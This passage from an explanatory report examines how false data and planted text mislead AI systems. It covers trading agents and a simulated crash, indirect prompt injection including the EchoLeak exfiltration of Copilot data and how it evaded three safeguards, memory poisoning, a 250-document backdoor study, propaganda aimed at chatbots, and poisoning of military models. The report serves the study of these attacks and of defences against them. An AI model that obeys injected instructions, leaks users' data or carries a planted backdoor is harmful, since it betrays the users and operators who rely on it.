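| Liu and colleagues, 60 days | 23.5% gain | 22.3% gain |
| Na and colleagues, three months, majority vote | 12.3 points better than simply holding the assets | 0.3 points better |

The model in the first row lost a quarter of the investor's money even without an attack, so it was unfit for trading. The agent that Yan and colleagues tested earned 7.8% when it read no news, so false news more than cancelled the benefit of reading news. Liu and colleagues' attack altered 16 of 60 decisions (26.67%) but hardly changed the return. False news from three rival methods raised the return to between 40 and 53%. In such short tests, luck can easily outweigh the effect of the attack. Na and colleagues found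 that a single changed decision typically cost nothing, while sustained attacks reduced returns by 1.5 to 12.4 points, depending on the design and the attack.

False prices can also mislead an agent. Yan and colleagues fed their agent prices showing that Microsoft and Apple had each fallen by about 60%, and it spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. When the reported prices jumped back the next day, it sold everything, and a day later it wrongly counted nine Apple shares among its holdings. Comparing the prices with a second feed would have exposed this attack at once, whereas confirming a reported arrest takes time.

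An adversary can profit from knowing what a trading agent will do next, even if the agent's owner loses nothing. In a two-month replay by Wang and Saxena, repeated false good news made the agent buy, and because the market was rising, its owner ended up $1,309 better off on average on $10,000 of capital. But each false item led to orders of about $16,000, including borrowed money, and someone who knew this in advance could have bought first and sold to the agent at a higher price. The researchers propose limiting how far one unverified report can change a position. A limit of $2,000 would reduce such an order by seven-eighths, even if the agent believed the report.

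### Many agents reading one headline

One small investor's order barely moves a large market, but many agents may react to the same headline together. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested three recent language models, each managing 300 shares. After an unsourced report of an accounting investigation, OpenAI's model sold in 77% of cases and the models from DeepSeek and Google sold in all of them, nearly always selling the whole position.

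The researchers also replayed the 2013 tweet. With the original wording, Google's model sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the AP hack or called the tweet a hoax. When "the President" replaced "Barack Obama", the model sold in 96% of cases. OpenAI's model nearly always held its shares and asked for confirmation. But all three models sold every time when given a version of the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off Emulex's market value in 16 minutes in 2000.

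The team then simulated a market in which agents followed these decisions and other traders bought whenever the price fell below the share's true value. The false headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. With 200 agents based on DeepSeek's model, the price fell by at least 5% in 92% of runs, and with 300 or more it fell that far in every run. Each agent sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within four minutes, faster than the other traders could absorb them.

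The simulated share was thinly traded, and crashing a more heavily traded one would take proportionally more agents. The number needed also depends on how the agents' decisions are timed. When their decision intervals varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. The simulation makes the mechanism credible, but the likelihood of such a crash depends on how many real agents hold the same share, which is not publicly known.

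The simulated price recovered within minutes, as real prices did in 2013, because traders who knew what the share was worth corrected the error. But with 400 agents, the investors who owned them still lost 5.2% of their holdings because the agents had sold near the bottom. An adversary could also profit within those few minutes. Someone who had bet $10 million on a fall in the S&P 500 before the AP tweet, and closed the bet at the lowest point, would have made about $89,000 before costs. There is no evidence that the hijackers did this, but the bets on the Paris thermometer paid out because of a similarly brief error.

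### Which safeguards stopped the simulated crash

Wang and Saxena tested several safeguards with 400 agents based on DeepSeek's model.

| Safeguard | Average largest fall after the false headline |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| The US exchanges' trading pause | 8.2% |
| Each agent stops trading after a 3% loss and cannot exceed 300 shares | 3.6% |
| New orders freeze for ten minutes after an unusually fast fall | 1.1% |
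| Agents act only on news that a second source confirms | 0.1% |

The exchange pause never started after the headline. It starts only if the price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5% above or below its average over the previous five minutes. The agents' orders came in over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. The freeze on agents' orders reacts much sooner, but it caused up to 2.4 false halts an hour in calm trading.

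A loss limit has to stop an agent from trading, not make it sell. When stop-loss orders at the same 3% threshold replaced the limit, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of sales triggered the next.

Confirmation by a second source worked best, but the simulation assumed that no second source would repeat the false headline. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. In April 2025, a program that required two sources could have counted CNBC and Reuters as two, although one was quoting the other. Checking a report's origin would not have exposed the 2013 hoax, because the tweet came from AP's account. Waiting five minutes for AP's denial would have worked, but a program that always waits that long loses most of the advantage of reading the news automatically.

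## Language-model agents that read the live web

A trading program that acts on a false headline can only buy or sell. Many language-model agents can do more, because their developers let them search the web, open files, send emails or run code while working on a user's request. The pages and emails an agent reads are its data stream, and anyone who can publish a page or send an email can add text to it. Planted text can manipulate the agent without being false, because the model may treat it as an instruction and carry it out.

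### Why text can act as a command

A thermometer reading can be wrong, but it is always a number, and the software that receives it uses it only as a temperature. A language model receives everything as text. The software around it joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved pages into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then computes

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ),

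the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give priority to the developer and the user. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is a tendency learned from examples, which no part of the software enforces. A sentence from a stranger's web page enters the formula in the same way as a sentence from the user.

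Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into fields meant for names. Programmers can largely prevent this by checking that each field has the expected format. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that this remedy does not work for language models, because ordinary language has no fixed format to check.

A prompt injection is text that overrides a model's instructions. Researchers first assumed that the user would type it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection, in which the text arrives with retrieved content. The adversary plants instructions where an agent is likely to find them, such as on a web page that ranks well in searches. When a user later makes an ordinary request, the agent's search tool retrieves the page and adds it to the model's input. If the model follows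 the planted instructions, it may change its answer or use its tools for the adversary, who never had access to the agent.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built with GPT-4. In one case, text invisible to human readers of a web page affected Bing Chat in the browser's sidebar. Adversaries can also place injections in emails, shared code, images or a snippet that a user copies from a website. A short injection can make the agent fetch a longer one from elsewhere. If an email assistant can read and send messages, an injection could make it forward the injection to other people, spreading like a computer worm.

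None of this requires a gradient or a copy of the model, because a few plain sentences may be enough.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have permission to read. Thousands of companies were using it.

The attack, which the researchers named EchoLeak, begins when an employee receives an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asks Copilot about a project, Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents. Instructions in the email make Copilot pick out sensitive details and write them into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker's server. The employee sees at most a broken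 image. The email also contains an instruction not to mention it, so nothing in the answer identifies the email as the source.

Microsoft had placed three safeguards along this path.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a request to a human colleague |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | It missed one way of writing a link |
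| A rule that blocks images from unapproved websites | An approved Microsoft service passed the request on |

Treating the three safeguards as independent would have greatly overstated the protection, because the researchers studied them one at a time and adjusted the attack until it passed each one. If each safeguard independently stopped 90% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three.

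Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did have to use Copilot, and the leak could contain only what Copilot had retrieved for that answer. Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public. The attack worked on a widely used product, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

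### Documents and notes that keep working

How long planted text keeps working depends on where it ends up.

| Where the planted text ends up | How long it can work | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Until the conversation ends | Start a new one |
| A retrieval store | As long as the document stays there | Delete the document |
| The assistant's memory | In every later conversation | Delete the saved note |
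| The model's parameters | Possibly as long as the model is in use | Train further or replace the model |

A retrieval store is a collection of documents, such as a company's manuals and support tickets, that software searches before the model answers. A common design turns each passage d and each question q into a list of numbers and measures their similarity:

s(q, d) = q·d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).

The software then adds the few highest-scoring passages to the model's input. If it picks five out of a million, a planted passage needs only to outrank all but four of the others, so the sheer number of other passages doesn't keep it out. Outranking them is hard when hundreds of genuine passages answer the same question, and even if the planted passage is picked, four genuine ones may appear beside it. But it will probably come first if nothing else in the store covers the question. As with poisoned chatbot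 ratings, honest data help only if they concern the same subject.

Greshake and colleagues listed document collections as a route for injections, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats retrieval as a target separate from the stages of training. By recording who added each passage, an operator can remove everything from a bad source, provided someone notices the problem.

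An assistant's memory consists of notes it keeps between conversations, such as a user's preferred writing style. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant their own notes there through website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. In links from 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including a security vendor, and several gave health or financial advice. Free software for making such buttons was promoted as a way for websites to "build presence in AI memory".

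Microsoft counted attempted attacks but did not measure how many succeeded. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and several attacks on Copilot no longer worked when its researchers retried them. Nobody knows how many people have such a note in their assistant's memory or how much it changes the advice they get. Microsoft also warns that if a trusted website has a comment section, the assistant could trust what strangers write there.

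Unlike EchoLeak, the button puts the company's text where the user's own request normally goes, so a safeguard against outside text will not detect it. Users can review their saved memories and delete notes they did not make, though few would think to. An assistant that always asked before saving a note would expose most of these attempts.

### What 250 documents did to a model

Developers train language models on text from the public web, so an adversary can try to influence a model by publishing text there. Earlier research assumed that the adversary needs to control a certain percentage of the training data. For a large model, even 0.1% is an enormous amount of text.

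*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged this assumption. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch and planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the intended behaviour was harmless gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens.

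They measured gibberish by perplexity,

exp( −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens in the model's output. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Text without the trigger stayed normal.

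| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the poison's effect, probably because the trigger appeared in none of that text. The researchers found the same pattern when they made a model switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

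The result is solid for the models tested, but many accounts overstate it. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Anthropic notes that more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, may be harder to plant. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, but a real adversary has to get them past the developer's selection and filters. Anthropic regards that as the main obstacle, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer.

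The study also did not test whether 250 documents can change a model's answers about a subject that many other documents cover, such as a well-known war.

### Does the Pravda network work through training or through search?

The Pravda network is probably the largest known attempt to influence chatbots through the web. It consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently with few human readers. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the network may be publishing for AI models, a tactic they called "LLM grooming".

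The articles could affect a chatbot's answers if the model learns from them in training or if the chatbot finds them when it searches the web. An operator can drop a website from its search results in minutes, but false information in the model's parameters is much harder to find and remove.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, looked for evidence that AI models are trained on Pravda pages. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The archive contained 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. This is still a tiny share, since each monthly release holds around 2 billion pages.

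DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from these pages, because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. DFRLab instead tested the model on older propaganda. Given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about alleged biological weapons laboratories, the model completed the rest almost word for word. The archive held at least 17 copies of that article. But the model reproduced nothing from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so being in the archive does not guarantee an effect on the model. The RT result shows only that the model had memorised the text, and a chatbot built on the model might still reject the claims when a user asks about them.

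DFRLab concludes that the training data of language models "has already been compromised", and cites the 250-document study as a reason for alarm. That study planted a backdoor with a unique trigger, so its results don't show how 40,000 pages of propaganda affect a model's answers about Ukraine. The 40,000 pages still justify filtering, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Pravda sites from its training data.

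Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, argue that the problem lies mainly in search. A data void is a topic that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search brings up whatever else exists. In April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Russian disinformation, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim. Nearly all the Pravda citations were in answers to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories. If training had changed the models broadly, the researchers would have expected such citations in answers to general questions too.

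Alyukov and colleagues' figure of 5% is far below the 33% that the company NewsGuard had reported a month earlier. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own study used only 13 questions, so its 416 answers are weak evidence about other questions. Citations are also a poor test of whether a model absorbed a claim in training, because it could repeat the claim without citing anything.

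*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), published by the disinformation monitor GDI, reports a newer test limited to data voids. Two models each gave 128 answers to questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and other media ignore.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of these, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
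| Of these, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |

"Repeated" includes answers that attribute the claim to Russia and warn the reader, so the first row cannot be compared with the 5% above. A fairer comparison is the share of all answers that presented the claim as true, which is the first row multiplied by the last. That share was about 20% for Claude and about 34% for Mistral. These rates apply to questions chosen for their lack of reliable coverage, and chatbots do better on a broader set. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR asked 30 questions and found Pravda cited as a source in only two cases.

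One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI it had not, so mainstream media did not cover its capture. This example suggests that Alyukov and colleagues distinguish too sharply between information gaps and manipulation. Anyone who invents an event also creates a data void, because reliable media rarely report that something has not happened. A network with millions of articles can fill many such gaps.

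The evidence for the search route is therefore good, while the training route remains possible but unproven for Pravda. Blocking known sites from search results does not fully close the search route. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, these sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it, for one. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim did not clearly change (10 and 13 of 34), perhaps because other sites had repeated the same stories.

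Some propaganda sites also pose as legitimate organisations. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of answers treated the organisation's material as a legitimate part of the debate or endorsed it, while 52% rejected or debunked the claims. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was never part of the public ChatGPT. Mistral pointed out that the researchers had used a raw model without the safeguards of its finished product.

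### How often injections succeed

Attack success rates depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

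If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 20 attempts 98% of the time (1 − 0.822²⁰). The actual rate was lower even after 200 attempts, so some attacks seem to have failed consistently while others worked quite easily. An attacker can find out which ones work by subscribing to the same assistant and testing them there, which leaves no trace at the victim's company.

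Attack success rates vary widely between models on LivePI, an independent benchmark. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard with results from May 2026, lists rates of 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% against Kimi K2.5, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the lowest rate can be enough for an attacker if many agents read the same page. At 10.7%, a page that 1,000 agents visited would hijack about 107 of them on average.

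Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the newer ones are more resistant. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 had improved on its predecessors against direct injections, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* concluded from the model's results on indirect injections that an agent's security still depended on the permissions and controls around the model. The February figures therefore do not represent the risk for today's best models. They do show that a rate measured in one setting, or from a single attempt, is a poor predictor of the rate in other settings or attempts.

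### Training, filters and separation

Training a model to ignore injected instructions protects every product built on that model. But developers cannot train it to ignore all instructions in outside text, because users often want an agent to follow some of them. Someone who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the manual. The model has to distinguish instructions that serve the user's purpose from those that don't, and an adversary can write instructions that only appear to serve that purpose.

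Input filters look for suspicious text before it reaches the model. They are an easy way to stop crude attacks, but EchoLeak passed one by sounding like normal office mail, and Reddy and Gujral warn that attackers can also encode their instructions. The agent's output is easier to filter in one respect, because web addresses, unlike sentences, have a fixed format, so software can check them against a list of approved sites. EchoLeak got around such a list only because one of the approved services would fetch pages from any site.

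Reddy and Gujral's main recommendation is to separate trusted from untrusted text. The software would label every email from outside the organization as external, and the developer would instruct the model never to follow instructions in labeled text. This gives the model information it otherwise lacks, but requires a record of where each piece of text came from. The label and the email still enter the same sequence of tokens, so the model may follow the email's instructions anyway. A stricter version keeps external emails separate from internal documents. Microsoft reportedly added an option of this kind after EchoLeak, but Copilot may miss relevant information when it is used.

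### Limiting what an agent may do

Ordinary program code can enforce limits on an agent's actions regardless of what text the model has read. TechRepublic recommends that such code check every use of a tool against the user's permissions, and that a person approve payments, data exports and anything destructive. The permission check alone would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to read all the files involved and the harm came from sending their contents outside the organization.

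EchoLeak needed an agent that could read text from a stranger, access private data and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities would have stopped it. For example, an agent that has opened an email from outside could be blocked from loading outside images or sending messages until the user approves, but still be able to summarise the email. But many useful tasks need all three abilities, such as answering a customer's email with details from the customer's file. Users would then get frequent approval requests and might start accepting them without looking. Approval works better if the program shows the actual recipient and data instead of the model's description of them, because an injection can change the description.

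This seems the strongest of the four defences against hijacked actions, because it does not depend on the model recognising the attack. It does much less against false information, because a chatbot that wrongly reports the capture of a village has performed no forbidden action. Trading agents also changed more decisions in response to false news than to planted commands. To guard against false information, a model has to say in its answer how weak the evidence is. When GDI asked about Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim of its capture to Russia's defence ministry and said that every report it had found came from Russian state media, with no independent confirmation. Mistral, asked the same question eight times, sometimes gave a similar warning and sometimes stated the capture as a fact.

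## Military decision support and early warning

Armies use language models and image classifiers to sort more intelligence than their analysts can read. A wrong answer can lead to an air strike, and an adversary trying to cause an error may have satellites, transmitters and a national budget. Armies have long tried to deceive enemy scouts, and they now have reason to deceive the software that does much of the scouting.

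### What Maven takes in, and where people decide

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US military, puts intelligence from many sources on one map and helps staff choose targets. Its inputs include drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals, documents, and the positions of friendly forces and civilians, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East connected Maven to 179 data sources, and the number has grown since. Officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). At two minutes a page, reading all of it would take 25,000 people working eight hours a day, so analysts mostly see what the software has selected.

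| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks possible targets in live images | Confirm or correct the labels |
| Interpretation | Answers questions, finds patterns in thousands of detections, suggests courses of action | Ask the questions and judge the answers |
| Choice of weapon | Ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by time, distance and fuel | Pick one |
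| Strike | Passes on the order and shows images of the result | Give the order |

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but its figures cover speed and staffing, not the share of targets that were wrong. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. If 20 people had spent all 24 hours checking those targets, each target would have received about 29 minutes of one person's time. The real number of reviewers is not public, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets in advance.

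### Data as a target

Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that corrupting data becomes a military strategy once armies rely on AI decision systems. Russia, China and Israel are introducing such systems, and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find American bases. An opponent gains by disabling or misleading a system that commanders depend on, so attacks will target data centres, undersea cables and the data itself as well as ships and tanks. Decision systems usually work better with more data, so armies add commercial and public sources. This gives opponents more to attack, because outsiders can put false data into those sources but cannot easily do so with a military radar. AI also makes images and documents easier to forge.

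Bresnick and Probasco also expect the damage to spread beyond the system the attacker targeted, causing economic losses, civilian harm or escalation. If a navy corrupted public shipping data to hide a convoy, for example, it would also mislead the ports, insurers and coastguards that use the same data.

Their argument about motive is convincing, but an attacker who publishes false documents cannot see whether an enemy system has read them or what it concluded. The attacker has less than black-box access and so cannot adjust the attack until it works. A planner who needs a result on a particular day may prefer a missile strike, because satellite images can show the damage.

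*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council study with the office of NATO's chief scientist, concludes that military AI brings no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability, but that interference matters more once an alliance depends on these systems to see what is happening and make decisions under pressure. This conclusion is informed opinion, based on interviews, a workshop and scenario exercises.

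### False positions and wooden rocket launchers

Falsified inputs are common and well documented in war. OPSGROUP, an association of people who plan and fly international flights, estimated that false GPS signals affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August, mostly near conflict zones. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the shipping analysis company Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day with disrupted position data in and around the Persian Gulf. That count includes jamming, which blocks the signal and is easier to notice than a false position. A false position can also dominate the output of the filter that combines a vehicle's sensor readings, as it did in the tests on self-driving software.

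Ship positions are even easier to falsify. Large ships broadcast their identity and position in radio messages that carry no digital signature, and public websites collect these messages. In June 2021 the websites showed a British and a Dutch warship leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, while live webcams showed both ships still in Odesa. The sender remains unknown. A few days later the British ship did sail close to Crimea, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. The false track had therefore appeared when both sides were watching for such a move.

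Decoys can deceive an enemy without any radio signals. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine had built wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher. According to Ukrainian officials, Russian drones spotted the copies and passed on their locations, and Russia fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. The builders of a decoy can also tell whether it worked, because they can see whether a missile arrives.

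These reports show that armies routinely put false values into the kinds of feed that systems like Maven use, but none of them establishes that an AI system made the mistake.

### Two failures without a known adversary

In spring 2026 the US military prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report said it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. CNN reported this in September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. As Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* explains, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into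 a standard intelligence report.

Officials called off the operation while boarding teams were getting ready and aircraft were in the air, after examining the report more closely and finding that a chatbot had produced its contents. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the services have no common rules for catching them. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because readers trust a standard report and nothing in this one showed that its central claim came from a chatbot. Nobody is known to have planted anything, but an adversary who could get a forged cargo document into the public sources might produce the same kind of report on purpose.

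The other failure was not caught before two American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. Pentagon investigators put the number of children killed at 123, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which follows a Bloomberg report. A UN-backed mission put the total death toll at more than 150.

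The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Walls and separate entrances had divided it from the compound years before the strike, and satellite images showed a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The order for an overwhelming first attack left less time to check targets, and the military had cut staff who work on protecting civilians. Some personnel also relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

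Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Both parts of the reply may be accurate, because software can work as designed on a wrong record. If so, the staff's expectation was wrong, and as a result nobody did the check. After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The full investigation remains unpublished, so all the press accounts rely on officials' descriptions of it.

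An outdated record in a targeting database has the same effect as a forged one, so Minab is evidence of what a forged record could do, though not that anyone has planted one.

### Poison that waits for a war

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes how an adversary could corrupt a military model without entering a military network. Defence agencies often take a public model and train it further on their own data. If the public model or the public data used to train it has been poisoned, the agency itself brings the poison into its secret systems. Many agencies may reuse the same model, so one successful attack can affect all of them.

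The effects of poisoned data depend on what the model does. A poisoned image classifier might miss enemy vehicles or label friendly ones as hostile. A poisoned supply forecast might send spare parts to the wrong places for months, and staff would probably attribute the errors to ordinary drift. Hershkovitz considers satellite surveillance especially exposed because people cannot easily check what is in orbit. In the memorandum, Hershkovitz also rules out checks by other sensors, which seems too strong, since ground telescopes and other countries' satellites observe many of the same objects.

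Dormant poisoning worries Hershkovitz most. It plants a backdoor with a military trigger, such as a pattern painted on enemy vehicles, a phrase in a command system or a kind of radio interference that occurs only in combat. Ordinary testing has little chance of finding it. Suppose one test image in a million happens to contain the trigger. The chance that 100,000 random test images include it even once is

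1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%,

and a single error among 100,000 would not stand out. If the trigger appears only in wartime, the chance is zero.

The attacker also has difficulties, having to choose the trigger years ahead without knowing which models the army will adopt, and being unable to test it on the finished system. Further training can weaken a backdoor, as it did with one in the 250-document study. Hershkovitz illustrates dormant triggers with a sticker that makes a classifier misread a stop sign, but the cited experiment used normally trained models. The sticker manipulates the input, so a clean training set would not have prevented the error.

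The evidence for poisoning of military systems is much weaker than for false positions. Hershkovitz lists four representative cases of poisoning, none involving a military system: the chatbot Tay, manipulations of Wikipedia and an image collection, the Pravda network, and a research study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues that states may poison each other's military models, but its examples are hypothetical. So is the example of altered vehicle images in an article by the trade publication ExecutiveGov. A government that discovered such an attack would have good reasons to keep it secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare.

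Hershkovitz points out that commanders who suspect their AI system has been poisoned may slow down, overrule it or stop using it. An adversary could try to cause this just by claiming to have poisoned a model, and the army could not easily disprove the claim.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Early warning is the hardest case because the decision may concern nuclear weapons. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The computer used data from new satellites that watched American missile fields for the glow of rocket engines, and it rated the warning at the highest level of reliability. Relations between the two countries were very bad, as Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

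Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors what the warning meant. He reported a malfunction. He later said he had reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he knew engineers had rushed the system into service. Specialists who watched the satellite images saw no missiles, and the ground radars did not confirm the attack. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected off high clouds towards the satellites.

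Petrov said afterwards that he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. He did not control any missiles, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a different report. He could be sceptical because he knew how the system could fail, had other sensors to compare it with, and had an idea of what a real attack would look like. An adversary who knew that Soviet officers dismissed warnings of small attacks could exploit that expectation by beginning with five missiles aimed at the command posts.

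### Rare attacks, short deadlines and an opponent who reacts

A spam filter sees thousands of real attacks a day, whereas no warning system has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. Its operators cannot measure how often it would miss one, and they have to estimate what an alarm means from guesses. Suppose a real attack occurs once in 1,000 years and the system always detects it, but also raises a false alarm once in ten years. The odds that an alarm is real are then

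0.001 : 0.1, or 1 to 100.

If a second, independent sensor confirms 99% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms, its agreement multiplies the odds that an attack is real by 99, from about 1:100 to about even. Agreement from a third independent sensor of the same quality raises them to about 98:1. But if the adversary can trigger the second and third sensors as well, their agreement adds no evidence that the attack is real.

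An adversary could also use false alarms to hide a real attack. In the example, one extra false alarm a month would lower the odds that an alarm is real from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 12,000, and operators would learn to ignore the system. Raising the system's alarm threshold would stop the false alarms but might also make it miss the attack. Opponents can look for that threshold in peacetime by flying towards a border or switching on a transmitter and watching the response.

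Short missile flight times make it harder to check a warning. A missile launched from another continent arrives in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine in perhaps half that. Detection, checking, reporting and the decision must all fit within that time. The five-minute wait that would have exposed the false tweet about the White House could use up much of it.

Military precautions against a possible attack can make a false warning seem true. When an army puts bombers on alert, it changes what the opponent's sensors detect, and the opponent may raise its own alert in response. The first army's sensors detect this, which seems to confirm the original warning. As each side reacts to the other, one false reading can lead to a growing number of accurate readings of real military activity. A grid operator who doubts a forecast doesn't face this problem, because starting an extra power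 station doesn't affect the weather. The Atlantic Council study concludes that damage and casualties on the ground drive escalation more than the use of AI does, which suggests that alerts alone may often be survivable. It also warns that fast, opaque systems leave more room for misperception.

### Does a human in the loop catch the error?

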